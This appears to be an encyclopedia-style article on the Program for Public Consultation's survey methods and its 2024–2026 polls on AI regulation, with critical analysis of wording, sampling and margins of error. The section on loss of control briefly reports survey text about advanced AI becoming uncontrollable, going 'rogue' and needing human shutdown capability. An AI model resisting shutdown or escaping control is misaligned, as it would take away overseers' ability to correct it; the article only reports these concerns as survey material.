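# The Program for Public Consultation and its surveys on AI regulation, nuclear weapons and Iran

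## The program and how its policymaking simulations work

The Program for Public Consultation (PPC), directed by the political psychologist Steven Kull, is a survey group in the University of Maryland's School of Public Policy. PPC asks samples of Americans what the government should do about issues under debate in Washington, from Social Security to the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), and reports the answers to officials and the press. It mainly uses policymaking simulations, which are online surveys in which respondents read a briefing, rate arguments for and against a proposal, and then recommend for or against it. PPC also runs short-question surveys, which give a sentence or two of description and no arguments. Both kinds report the percentage of respondents who favor a proposal, but only the simulations measure opinion after respondents have read a briefing and considered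 arguments.

### Origins, allies and money

PPC grew out of the Program on International Policy Attitudes (PIPA). Kull's Center on Policy Attitudes and the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM) set up PIPA jointly in 1992, according to the university repository's page on PIPA. PIPA's early reports covered American opinion on Bosnia, Somalia, Haiti and UN peacekeeping, according to *Curriculum Vitae* (Ramsay, 2019). Clay Ramsay was one of PIPA's three founders and its research director until 2017.

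It is hard to determine when PIPA became PPC. The Program for Public Consultation mentions a formal founding in its online archive but gives no year, and CISSM's profile *Clay Ramsay* treats PPC as PIPA's present name. The earliest study under PPC's name in the repository's PIPA collection dates from February 2011. It asked respondents to deal with the federal budget deficit and made them accept tradeoffs, much as the later simulations do. Polls continued to appear under PIPA's name until at least October 2012.

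Kull's guiding idea is older than PPC. For *Misreading the Public* (1999), Kull and I. M. Destler, a professor of public policy at Maryland, interviewed members of the foreign policy community. They found a widespread belief, strongest in Congress, that the public had turned isolationist after the Cold War and opposed foreign aid, the United Nations and sending troops on peacekeeping missions. Kull and Destler then reviewed polling data, held focus groups, and concluded that the belief was a myth. Americans did complain that their country played the dominant leader too often, but they wanted to share the work with other nations, particularly through the UN.

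A PIPA poll from November 2010 shows how such a misreading can happen. PIPA asked 848 randomly selected adults what share of the federal budget goes to foreign aid and what share would be appropriate. The median guess was 25 percent and the median appropriate share was 10 percent, while the true share was 1 percent. So a person who tells a pollster that the country spends too much on aid may well be content with ten times what it spends. Much of the case for briefing people before asking their views rests on examples like this.

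Other researchers have since found that officials misjudge the public on other subjects. Duck of Minerva's *Why Do Opinion Leaders Misjudge Public Attitudes* (2019) reports that opinion leaders in a 2016 survey misjudged public views on deporting migrants, and cites a 2018 study by Broockman and Skovron that found similar errors among more than 3,000 state legislators. These findings support the first half of Kull's argument. Whether a simulation gives officials a more accurate picture is a separate question that depends on the method.

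PPC's closest ally is Voice of the People (VOP), a nonpartisan organization that Kull founded in 2012 (Voice of the People, *Our Team*). The two share most of their staff. PPC's associate director is also VOP's vice president, and PPC's *Staff* page lists many of the same people. VOP sponsors simulation surveys and takes the findings to Congress and the media. Voice of the People's *About Us* contrasts the public's supposed polarization with the common ground that VOP's surveys reveal, and PPC's *About Us* credits VOP with identifying more than 250 policy positions that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats support. In PPC's headlines, a "bipartisan majority" means more than half of each party's supporters in the sample, regardless of what independents think. An organization devoted to finding agreement has a reason to emphasize it, so a headline may leave out results that show less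 agreement.

ProPublica's *Voice Of The People Inc*, drawn from tax filings, puts VOP's 2024 revenue at $153,317, all from contributions, and its expenses at $194,196. VOP paid Kull nothing. The Democracy Fund, a Washington foundation, earlier gave VOP a grant for surveys on seven policy topics. Supporters of the group's international polling included the Rockefeller and Ford foundations and the Ploughshares Fund, which funds work on reducing nuclear dangers. PPC's description of itself lists no current funders.

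CISSM remains a partner on security questions. It has carried out dozens of opinion studies since 1992, some with PPC and others with the University of Tehran and the Toronto firm IranPoll, according to CISSM's *Public Opinion on International Policies*.

### What a respondent goes through

A simulation consists of modules, one for each proposal. According to Voice of the People's *What is a Policymaking Simulation?*, respondents in each module receive a short briefing, evaluate arguments for and against the proposal, and then make a recommendation to elected officials. The questionnaire for PPC's 2025 AI survey, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, is an example of this procedure.

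PPC told respondents the survey would take about 20 minutes. It opened with a general account of AI and its benefits, such as earlier detection of tumors. It then described the harms that worry people and noted that some experts think the most serious of these worries are exaggerated. Respondents were asked how much they had already heard about these topics. The survey then distinguished between regulation that waits until a product has hurt someone and regulation that steps in beforehand.

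The survey then presented its first proposal, which would require new AI programs to pass tests before anyone uses them for important decisions, such as granting a loan or covering a medical treatment. It explained what the tests would look for, who would run them, and what would happen if a program failed. Respondents then read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order. After each argument, they rated it very convincing, somewhat convincing, somewhat unconvincing or very unconvincing. They did not have to choose a side at this stage, so they could find arguments for and against testing equally convincing.

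The survey then repeated the proposal and asked respondents to rate it from 0 to 10, where 0 means "not at all acceptable", 5 "just tolerable" and 10 "very acceptable". Next, it asked whether they favored or opposed the proposal. On pre-testing, 70 percent of the sample gave a rating above 5 and 79 percent were in favor, so at least 9 percent of the sample favored the proposal while finding it tolerable at best.

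The number of arguments varies by module. Of the six proposals in the 2025 survey, pre-testing had ten arguments, four others had four each, and government audits of AI programs already in use had none of their own. For audits, respondents went straight from the description to the verdict, having just considered the arguments about pre-testing. In every module with arguments, one in favor came first, and the questionnaire does not indicate that PPC varied the order.

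An ordinary poll records people's current opinions, however well or poorly informed, so it is a better guide to how a proposal would fare if it came up tomorrow. A simulation estimates what a sample of the public would recommend after some reading that most people will never do.

### Who checks the text

The quality of a simulation depends on its wording, since respondents see little else. PPC develops its surveys with input from experts on all sides of an issue. Its stated aim is for the briefings to be accurate and balanced and for the arguments to be the strongest that each side is making. Ramsay's account of six surveys on government spending mentions vetting by congressional staff from both houses and both parties. Maryland Matters' *In effort to improve public policy* (2023) reports that advocates for and against a policy vet the information and the questions.

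PPC does not name these reviewers in its 2024 AI report or its 2025 AI questionnaire, so outsiders cannot ask them what they objected to or whether PPC changed the text in response. PPC does publish the whole questionnaire, with footnotes that trace the proposals to bills and some of the opposing arguments to real opponents. The case against pre-testing, for example, draws on the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that had urged the government to avoid precautionary rules for AI. These footnotes are better evidence of balance than a general assurance that experts reviewed the text, though they do not show which arguments PPC left out.

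### Deliberative polling as a comparison

The best-known method similar to PPC's is deliberative polling, which Stanford political scientist James Fishkin invented. It too starts from a representative sample and vetted briefing materials, and Fishkin also holds that people need more than facts. In a passage that Colorado Politics (2026) quotes, he writes that deliberation gives people access to arguments for and against an action and lets them reach "considered judgments" on their merits.

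A deliberative poll brings together a group of usually around 500 people, who read about the proposals, then discuss them and put questions to experts. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes this process in an online session. Respondents in a simulation read alone, so they cannot ask what a phrase in the briefing means or hear someone else raise a consideration missing from it. However, they also can't be swayed by a talkative participant, and PPC can survey well over a thousand people at modest cost.

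James S. Fishkin of Stanford University measures opinion before and after deliberation to explore "how opinions would change if they were more informed". *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization*, by Fishkin and colleagues, analyzes the national experiment America in One Room, which looked at both partisan differences over specific policies and how warmly people rated the other party. PPC's 2025 survey, by contrast, asked for a verdict on each proposal only once, at the end, so there is no earlier answer to compare it with.

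Since 2019, PPC and VOP have also run forums in congressional districts, where some of the people who took a simulation discuss the topic and the findings with their member of Congress. The forums take place after the survey, so what participants learn from each other there does not affect the published percentages.

### Do the briefings change minds, and in whose direction?

The evidence that briefings change people's opinions is weak. The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) reports that one-third of participants in its district consultations said the process had caused them to reconsider their positions. But people can reconsider a position without changing it, and their reports of their own open-mindedness are a weak measure of either. The consultations also include forums, whereas most PPC respondents only fill in a survey. To measure a briefing's effect, PPC would have to ask the final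 question of a comparable group that had not read the briefing, or ask the same people before and after reading it. The 2025 AI questionnaire includes neither comparison.

This gap matters because of an old objection to all such exercises, that whoever writes the briefing steers the result. Critics raised it against the public forums of the group AmericaSpeaks, and one defender answered that diverse organizations had helped prepare the materials. Good Authority's *Final Thoughts on the America Speaks Forums* grants that this could have reduced the bias but leaves the question open, and much the same question remains open for PPC.

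The pre-testing module shows how a briefing could steer respondents without any false statement. Before presenting any arguments, the briefing compares tests for AI with the tests that the government requires for new drugs. The first argument in favor builds on this comparison, while the first argument against has to begin by disputing it, on the grounds that AI programs are nothing like drugs. A reviewer might judge each sentence fair and still overlook that one side's analogy has become part of the neutral background. A different author could have compared AI with ordinary software, which reaches the market without a federal test. Nobody can tell from a survey with a single version of the text whether this would move the result by one point or by fifteen.

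PPC responds to the concern about slant by pointing to its procedures. People on different sides check the wording, PPC includes the strongest opposing arguments, and anyone can read the questionnaire or take the simulation online. Kull told Maryland Matters that forum participants who have worked through both sides "are usually not that strident" and can hold a more nuanced conversation. That is a merit in a method of consultation, but it does not answer the charge of slant, because a briefing can shape a mild opinion as much as a fierce one.

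### Who answers

Even a well-written survey represents the public only if its respondents resemble the public. In a probability-based sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. For example, a firm might draw addresses at random and recruit the people who live there. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small payments, so a given citizen's chance of being included is unknown. PIPA's 2010 polls used random selection. For its 2025 AI survey, PPC used opt-in panels from Cint, Dynata and Prodege, and another company, QuantifyAI, managed the data collection. The survey's response rate was 7.9 percent.

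PPC corrects for this in two stages. According to its *Methodology* page, before and during fieldwork it invites extra people from groups that respond less, such as younger adults and people with less formal education, and stops accepting respondents from a demographic group once its quota is full. Afterwards, it weights the answers to match census figures on age, race, gender, education, income, region and several other traits, as well as the national balance of party affiliation. Weights in the 2025 survey ranged from 0.13 to 2.36, with an average of 1, so the most heavily weighted answers counted about 18 times as much as the most lightly weighted.

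The surveys also include checks for bots and for careless or dishonest respondents. The survey software looks for duplicate devices. Respondents have to pick the odd word out of a list of weekdays that contains "April", and they fail another test if they claim to have won an Olympic gold medal in the past week. PPC removes those who go through the first quarter of the survey at about three times average reading speed. This speed check is especially important in a simulation, because a person who skipped the briefing has in effect answered an ordinary poll. But the check is lenient, since a respondent who skims at twice the normal speed passes.

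### The margin of error

PPC reports a margin of error of plus or minus 3.0 points for the 2025 AI survey, and prints the formula:

margin = √((1 + variance of the weights) / sample size)

Without weighting, the variance of the weights is zero, and the margin for 1,202 respondents is √(1 / 1,202) = 0.029, or 2.9 points. Weighting raises it to 3.0. PPC does not report the variance, but a margin of 3.0 points implies a value of about 0.08, since √(1.08 / 1,202) = 0.030. The unequal weights reduce precision by as much as losing about 90 respondents would. The 3.0-point margin applies only to the whole sample, and for a subgroup of 300 people with similar weights it would be 6 points.

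The formula comes from the theory of random sampling. If a pollster repeatedly draws random samples of n people, the share who favor a proposal varies with a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the true share. The standard error is largest when p is one half, at 0.5 / √n. About 95 percent of samples fall within two standard errors of the true share, and doubling 0.5 / √n gives 1 / √n, which is PPC's formula before weighting.

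An opt-in survey does not draw its sample randomly from the population, so this reasoning does not apply. As Pew Research Center explains, a margin of error for such a sample must rely on modeling assumptions about what other samples from the same process would look like. Even if those assumptions hold, the margin covers only chance variation. If people who join panels differ from other people in ways the weighting does not correct, a sample of a million would have the same error as a smaller one, even though its margin would be nearly zero.

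Pew Research Center (2023) measured total survey error by giving the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults across three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples. It compared their answers with high-quality government data on 28 variables, including voting, health and family life. The average error of the opt-in samples was twice that of the probability-based panels. Some of the error comes from false answers, which weighting cannot correct. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) discusses evidence of significant measurement error in commercial opt-in surveys. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* describes a notorious case. A December 2023 poll by The Economist and YouGov found a striking amount of Holocaust denial among adults under 30, but when Pew asked a probability-based sample,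 very few young people denied the Holocaust.

Some survey researchers now dispute the ranking. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random selection is no longer a useful sign of accuracy. Both work for Verasight, a firm that sells both kinds of survey, and they disclose this. *Better Surveys Better Data* (2026), a set of slides from APPAM, an association of public policy researchers, takes the opposite view. It grants that opt-in panels sometimes do better, but argues that occasional success does not predict accuracy across questions and that the effect of fraud checks is uncertain because fraudsters adapt.

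PPC cites a comparison in which its sample beat all the other opt-in samples and came close to the probability-based ones. If that result holds up, its quotas and checks work better than most. But PPC is reporting on itself, and such comparisons depend on facts that a government survey can confirm, such as whether a person voted. No official figure exists for checking an opinion on a weapons treaty formed during a 20-minute survey.

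## What informed respondents said about AI regulation in 2024 and 2025

PPC has run two full simulations on AI. In February 2024 it put nine proposals to 3,610 registered voters, and from July 30 to August 7, 2025 it put six of the nine to 1,202 adults, in nearly the same words. In both surveys, every proposal won a bipartisan majority and overall support of at least 72 percent. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) reported the 2024 results by party in *Artificial Intelligence*. PPC's summaries leave out independents, whose answers appear only in the questionnaires, such as *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

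Percentage in favor of each proposal:

| Proposal | 2024 all | Rep. | Dem. | Ind. | 2025 all | Rep. | Dem. | Ind. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-testing of decision-making AI | 81 | 76 | 88 | 71 | 79 | 84 | 81 | 63 |
| Audits of decision-making AI already in use | 77 | 74 | 82 | 73 | 78 | 82 | 78 | 65 |
| Disclosure of training data to the government | 72 | 67 | 81 | 64 | 74 | 77 | 76 | 61 |
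| Labels on deepfakes | 83 | 83 | 85 | 76 | 80 | 83 | 81 | 65 |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign ads | 84 | 83 | 86 | 80 | 80 | 83 | 78 | 75 |
| Treaty against lethal autonomous weapons | 81 | 77 | 85 | 78 | 74 | 75 | 77 | 63 |
| Ban on sharing sexual deepfakes without consent | 86 | 85 | 87 | 83 | – | – | – | – |
| Federal AI agency | 74 | 68 | 81 | 68 | – | – | – | – |
| Treaty on large-scale AI, with inspections | 77 | 71 | 84 | 71 | – | – | – | – |

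In 2024 PPC showed six of the nine proposals to only two-thirds of the sample each, or about 2,400 people. It reported margins of error between 1.3 and 1.8 points, which are too low. The formula PPC used in 2025 gives margins of at least 1.7 points for the full sample and 2.0 for two-thirds of it, before any allowance for weighting.

### What the proposals would do

Three of the proposals concern AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. Pre-testing would require new programs to pass tests for legal compliance, security and bias before going into general use. The government or a third party it had verified would run the tests. Audits would apply similar tests to programs already in use, and the owner would have to fix any problems. The disclosure rule would require companies to give the government, on request, a summary of the data they used to train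 a program and an account of how they got it.

PPC traces these ideas to the European Union's AI Act and to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress. Kull, Lewitus and Thomas write in *Large bipartisan majorities favor government regulation of AI* that the three proposals come from the bill. PPC is more careful in its footnotes, where it calls the bill "similar". The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments, which are studies of a system's effects, according to the official congressional record, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). Requiring a study is much less demanding than requiring a product to pass a test before release, so the 79 percent who favored pre-testing in 2025 did not endorse the bill. For disclosure, PPC's 2025 footnotes also cite a California law on training data transparency.

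Deepfakes are AI-made images, audio or video of real people or events that seem authentic. The labeling rule would require a notice on every publicly distributed deepfake, and the notice would stay on screen throughout any video. Entertainment would be exempt if the person portrayed had consented. Several bills contain versions of this rule, including the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act. The ban on deepfakes in campaign advertising would cover campaigns and political action committees. It is based on a rule change that the Federal Election Commission sought comments on in 2023. The ban on sexual deepfakes would apply only to public distribution, so people could still make them for private use. PPC took this proposal from the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act and the DEFIANCE Act.

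The federal agency would watch for emerging problems, define best practices, advise Congress and enforce whatever rules Congress and the executive branch adopted. PPC based the proposed agency on Senator Michael Bennet's Digital Platforms Commission Act.

The remaining two proposals are treaties. One would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without a human decision at the time. The treaty would still allow AI to find a target and lock onto it. A UN agency would inspect members' weapons. The UN secretary-general, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots have called for such a ban. The other treaty would set rules for large-scale AI programs and create an international agency to inspect them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. PPC credits this idea to OpenAI, the UN secretary-general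 and the New York University professor Gary Marcus.

### The pre-testing module from start to finish

The briefing mentions the testing of new drugs twice, first as an example of preventive regulation and again when it introduces the pre-testing proposal. Respondents then rated ten arguments. The table lists the arguments in the order PPC presented them, with the percentage of respondents who found each one very or somewhat convincing.

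| Argument | Side | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should prevent mass harm from AI, as it does with drugs and chemicals | For | 86 | 83 |
| The government should wait for clear evidence of a problem, since caution hurts innovation | Against | 51 | 60 |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat their competitors | For | 84 | 84 |
| Industry can develop tests and standards faster than the government | Against | 59 | 64 |
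| A program for detecting benefit fraud wrongly accused thousands of people | For | 87 | 84 |
| Existing laws already make companies liable for harm | Against | 56 | 62 |
| Health insurers used AI to reject as many claims as possible | For | 87 | 82 |
| Companies that harm their customers lose them, so the market will solve this | Against | 49 | 59 |
| Many AI programs treat some groups worse than others | For | 81 | 77 |
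| Federal officials would build their own political bias into the tests | Against | 66 | 69 |

In 2025, between 77 and 84 percent of respondents found each argument for pre-testing convincing, and between 59 and 69 percent found each argument against it convincing. Many must have found arguments on both sides convincing. If 83 percent found the first argument in favor convincing and 60 percent the first argument against, the two shares add up to 143 percent, so at least 43 percent of the sample found both convincing, and as many as 60 percent could have.

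By the same arithmetic, since 79 percent ultimately favored pre-testing, at least 39 percent of the sample, or about half of supporters, favored it even though they found the argument about innovation convincing. For the argument about biased officials, the minimum is 48 percent of the sample, or about three-fifths of supporters. Much of the support for pre-testing therefore came from people who found at least one argument against it convincing.

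But part of the overlap may come from people who tend to agree with whatever a survey puts in front of them. A respondent who calls all ten arguments "somewhat convincing" may not have weighed any of them. The stronger ratings offer a little evidence that respondents did distinguish between arguments, since 39 percent found the first argument in favor "very convincing", compared with 20 percent for the first argument against. The Program for Public Consultation could clarify this further by publishing how people who found an opposing argument very convincing went on to vote.

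On the acceptability scale, 70 percent rated the proposal above the midpoint of 5 ("just tolerable"), 15 percent chose 5, and 15 percent rated it lower. When respondents gave their verdict, 79 percent favored the proposal and 20 percent opposed it.

More respondents found each of the five opposing arguments convincing in 2025 than in 2024, by 3 to 10 points, yet the total in favor fell by only 2. The same thing happened with deepfake labels, where the share convinced that existing defamation law makes labels unnecessary rose from 40 to 53 percent while support fell by 3 points. Respondents may have become more receptive to objections without changing their position, or the 2025 sample may have been readier to call any argument convincing. The second explanation is weaker, because most of the arguments in favor convinced fewer people in 2025.

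### Parties, independents and two different populations

Overall support was stable, but support within each party shifted considerably. Republican support for pre-testing rose from 76 percent in 2024 to 84 percent in 2025, while Democratic support fell from 88 to 81 percent. Republican support also rose by 8 points for audits and 10 points for disclosure, while Democratic support fell for all six proposals.

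One plausible explanation is that "the government" that would run the tests was Joe Biden's in February 2024 and Donald Trump's in August 2025. People may trust a regulator more when their own party appoints it. That would fit the results, since Republican support rose for the three proposals that give federal officials new powers over companies' programs, but not for the deepfake rules or the weapons treaty. PPC did not ask whom respondents had in mind, so this is a guess.

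In 2025 independents were less supportive than either party on every proposal. In 2024 this was true of six of the nine proposals, and on the other three they were about level with Republicans. In 2025, 63 percent of independents favored pre-testing, but only 52 percent rated it above "just tolerable". The opposing side did not persuade them, though, since they found all ten arguments less convincing than Republicans did. Forty-six percent of independents had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, compared with 27 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats. The party figures imply that independents made up about a sixth of the sample, or some 200 people, so their percentages have a margin of error of around 7 points.

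Reading the two surveys as a trend is risky because PPC used different panels and sampled registered voters in 2024 but adults in general, many of whom are not registered, in 2025. The share of independents who had heard nothing at all about recent AI developments rose from 8 percent to 21 percent, over eighteen months in which AI was constantly in the news. PPC probably reached a different kind of independent the second time, since people are unlikely to have forgotten about AI.

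Chance alone could have produced gaps of about 3 points between the two years, even if both samples had been random draws from one population. The 2-point changes on pre-testing and disclosure are within that range, and the drops of 3 and 4 points on deepfakes are close to its limit. The only clear decline was in support for the weapons treaty, which fell from 81 to 74 percent. The share who found the leading argument for the treaty convincing also fell, from 89 to 81 percent, while the share convinced by the opposing claim that such weapons would be more accurate and spare civilians rose from 54 to 60 percent.

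Support also varied more by education and by state than by party. In 2025, 93 percent of people with postgraduate degrees supported pre-testing, compared with 75 percent of those with a high school education or less. Support was 85 percent in the most Democratic states and 74 percent in the most Republican ones, even though Republicans were slightly more supportive than Democrats. PPC often cites results from "very red" places as further proof of agreement between the parties, but in this case those results show a gap that does not appear in the party figures.

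### Problems with the wording

The comparison with drugs favors supporters of pre-testing, and the 2024 module on large-scale AI similarly favors supporters of a treaty. Its neutral text describes the treaty as modeled on those for nuclear and biochemical weapons, so opponents have to begin their only argument by denying that AI is anything like those weapons.

The drug comparison is unlikely to be the main reason for the large majorities, because the deepfake modules contain no such analogy and drew about as much support as pre-testing did. It may still have added some percentage points to support for pre-testing.

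The arguments also differed in how specific they were. Two of the five arguments for pre-testing included cases of people harmed by AI programs, some of whom lost their homes after being falsely accused of fraud. None of the five arguments against included a comparable case, such as a useful product that reached patients late because of a testing rule. In both years, respondents rated the two arguments with victims "very convincing" more often than any of the other eight. An opponent of pre-testing could reasonably complain that PPC stated the case against in general terms but supported the case for with specific examples.

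Respondents also read that pre-testing would cost AI businesses money, that the businesses would pass the cost on to consumers, and that innovation would suffer. The briefing gave no estimate for the price of a test, the months of delay or the budget of a new agency, though it did say that experts expect AI to add several trillion dollars to the global economy. Unlike in PPC's budget exercises, respondents in the 2025 AI survey could choose all six protections without paying for any of them. The 79 percent who supported pre-testing did so without knowing its price, and support could be lower for a bill with a cost estimate.

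The briefing on the weapons treaty leaves out which countries oppose it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) notes that over one hundred countries support a ban but that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India, South Korea and Israel do not. Respondents read only a general warning that countries which refuse to sign would gain an advantage. Some might have changed their minds if they had known that most of the countries likely to refuse are major military powers. The argument for the treaty also came last, whereas every other module with arguments ended with the argument against.

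### How PPC presented the loss of control

The 2024 survey addressed the possible loss of human control over advanced AI in two places. One was the opening briefing, where respondents read, under "long term or hypothetical" concerns, that some experts fear highly autonomous programs could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, while others think this is an overreaction.

Before asking about a proposed treaty on large-scale AI, PPC described this fear again and added that some experts find it neither realistic nor based on evidence. It then cited a 2022 survey in which more than half of AI experts saw at least a 5 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction. The treaty would require that human operators can always shut down large-scale programs, that the programs are secure against hacking and misuse, and that they do not cause major unintended problems.

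Respondents then rated one argument for the treaty and one against it. The argument in favor, which 85 percent found convincing, was about hacked power grids, deepfake campaigns against other countries' politics, and AI that might "go rogue" and try to kill people. The argument against, which 58 percent found convincing, was that an international agency would gain sweeping power to inspect private businesses. In the end, 77 percent favored working toward the treaty.

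This is weaker evidence about the loss of control than it may appear, because a person who worried only about hackers also had good reason to support the treaty. The final question described it as a treaty "to regulate large-scale AI programs" and did not repeat that it would involve foreign inspectors. Respondents had read about the inspections a few screens earlier, so they were not misled, but Kull and colleagues report support for an organization with "intrusive powers", which goes beyond what the question asked. In 2025 PPC kept the opening passage about uncontrollable AI but dropped the treaty, so there is no second figure to compare with the 77 percent.

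### The White House plan and Kull's reading

In 2024 PPC published its results while a new House task force on AI was considering how the government should respond to deepfakes and biased algorithms, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the university's record of the study. By the summer of 2025 the federal government was moving away from regulation. Congress had just considered putting a ten-year limit on states' power to regulate AI in a budget bill, but removed the provision after opposition from both parties, according to Government Technology's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation*. On July 23, a week before PPC's survey began, the White House released its AI Action Plan.

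The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), from AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, criticizes "onerous" regulation and proposes to withhold federal AI funding from states with burdensome rules. It also accepts that states may pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, and it calls for more work on evaluating AI systems. PPC's press release describes the plan as opposed to government regulation of AI, which is roughly right but too simple.

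In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kull said that Americans are wary of regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI". He and two colleagues had written almost the same sentence about the 2024 survey. The description is fair, since respondents found the arguments on both sides convincing and then favored regulation.

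But the questionnaire does not mention the president's plan or which party sponsors the bills, so the result does not show that Republicans reject the plan. Leaving out this information is a strength if the aim is to learn what people think of a policy on its merits. In an actual debate, Republican voters would soon learn where Trump stood, and some of the 84 percent would probably follow him.

### Where the proposals stand in law

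Only one of the nine proposals, the Take It Down Act, has become federal law. The Act, which prohibits publishing sexual deepfakes without consent, passed the House by 409 to 2 and the Senate by unanimous consent, according to Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*. It became law in 2025, before PPC's second survey. It was also the most popular of the nine proposals, although polls probably had little influence on such a lopsided House vote.

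At the start of 2026, Voice of the People listed the labeling bills, the bill proposing the federal agency and a Senate bill against campaign deepfakes as still in committee. The Federal Election Commission's version of the campaign rule had never taken effect.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act has been around the longest. Its supporters first introduced it in 2019, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that backs it. Senator Ron Wyden reintroduced it in June 2025, and Representative Yvette Clarke did so in September. The Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2025) says the bill aims for "greater levels of transparency and accountability". LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) shows the Senate bill still in the commerce committee in September 2026. LegiScan lists 31 sponsors for the House version, which was also still in committee. All 31 are Democrats, although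 PPC links the bill to a proposal that 84 percent of Republican respondents supported.

In 2026 Congress turned to broader bills aimed at the most advanced models. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The audits in PPC's surveys would instead examine programs that decide on loans or benefits, whoever made them.

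A Senate draft from September comes closer to pre-testing. It would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). PPC's respondents never considered replacing state safeguards with federal ones. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state rules to remain but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

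## The short-question AI surveys of 2026

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, PPC ran a series of surveys called "Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?" in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. It released the results topic by topic, beginning with AI on July 16. PPC asked again about seven of the nine AI proposals from 2024, this time in short questions. All seven again won bipartisan majorities, nationally and in every state and district surveyed.

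### What respondents saw

The AI release, Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), combines two rounds of surveys. PPC surveyed 2,509 adults nationally in February, then 19,564 adults in the competitive states and districts between May 27 and June 25, with at least 600 in each state and 400 in each district. All respondents came from opt-in panels.

*Common Ground in the Battleground?* gives the wording PPC used in the states and districts. The pre-testing question has an introductory sentence about AI programs that affect insurance claims, loans and hiring, followed by a one-line proposal: "For new AI programs, require they first pass a government-designed test." Respondents could choose "favor" or "oppose". The longest AI question, on deepfake labels, has three sentences, two of which explain what a deepfake is. Respondents saw no arguments on either side.

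The national survey used the same wording and again included no arguments, as the questionnaire in the Program for Public Consultation's *National Common Ground Surveys* (2026) shows. PPC put the AI questions to a random four-fifths of the 2,509 people in the national sample, so the AI results are based on about 2,000 people. The AI questions were numbers 73 to 79, after questions on drug prices, immigration, trade and taxes.

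The wording leaned slightly toward the proposals. The introduction to the questions on testing and audits describes these measures as ways to make sure that AI programs follow regulations, protect data and avoid unintended biases, but doesn't mention cost or delay.

A reader could easily miss the change of format, because PPC's 2024 series had almost the same name. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024) explains that respondents in that series received briefings and arguments. In the July 2026 release, PPC still says it runs surveys in which respondents "are informed about and deliberate on" proposals, and it doesn't mention that these respondents had no briefing.

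### The results

Percentage in favor of each proposal. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest result among the 39 states and districts:

| Proposal | National | Rep. | Dem. | Ind. | Range, all | Range, Rep. | Range, Dem. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-testing of decision-making AI | 78 | 78 | 82 | 67 | 71–85 | 69–91 | 65–88 |
| Audits of decision-making AI already in use | 74 | 73 | 77 | 65 | 58–77 | 59–80 | 59–83 |
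| Labels on deepfakes | 86 | 89 | 88 | 76 | 82–91 | 80–93 | 84–95 |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign ads | 82 | 85 | 83 | 73 | 77–88 | 76–90 | 71–93 |
| Federal AI agency | 80 | 79 | 85 | 70 | 75–83 | 66–85 | 76–89 |
| Treaty on large-scale AI | 77 | 78 | 82 | 63 | 70–84 | 63–85 | 70–89 |
| Treaty against lethal autonomous weapons | 79 | 81 | 82 | 66 | 69–84 | 59–87 | 62–90 |

Independents were again the least supportive group on every proposal, and PPC again left them out of its press release. The gap was widest on the treaty for large-scale AI, which 63 percent of independents and 82 percent of Democrats favored.

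### Did leaving out the briefing matter?

The national totals are close to those of the 2024 simulation. Support for four proposals fell by 2 or 3 points, support for the large-scale AI treaty stayed at 77 percent, and support rose by 3 points for deepfake labels and by 6 for the federal agency. Support for the five proposals that PPC also tested in 2025 was within 6 points of that year's totals. Support changed more within the parties. Republican support for the agency rose from 68 percent in 2024 to 79 percent in 2026, while Democratic support for pre-testing fell from 88 to 82 percent.

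The totals may be similar because briefings change few minds about AI. Most people may already believe that a powerful technology needs rules, and a few paragraphs from each side may not change that. Another possible explanation is that briefings change minds in both directions. If 5 percent of the sample switched from opposing a proposal to favoring it and another 5 percent switched the other way, the total would stay the same.

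Both formats may also invite agreement. Every AI question offers a new protection and asks whether the respondent approves, and people tend to say yes to such questions. But the February respondents did not approve every proposal. They split 49 to 50 on opening wildlife lands to oil and gas production, and only 56 percent favored a tiny tax on buying stocks and bonds. PPC also removed people who gave the same answer all the way down the page. A habit of agreeing could have added some points to the AI results, but it is unlikely to have produced majorities of nearly 80 percent by itself.

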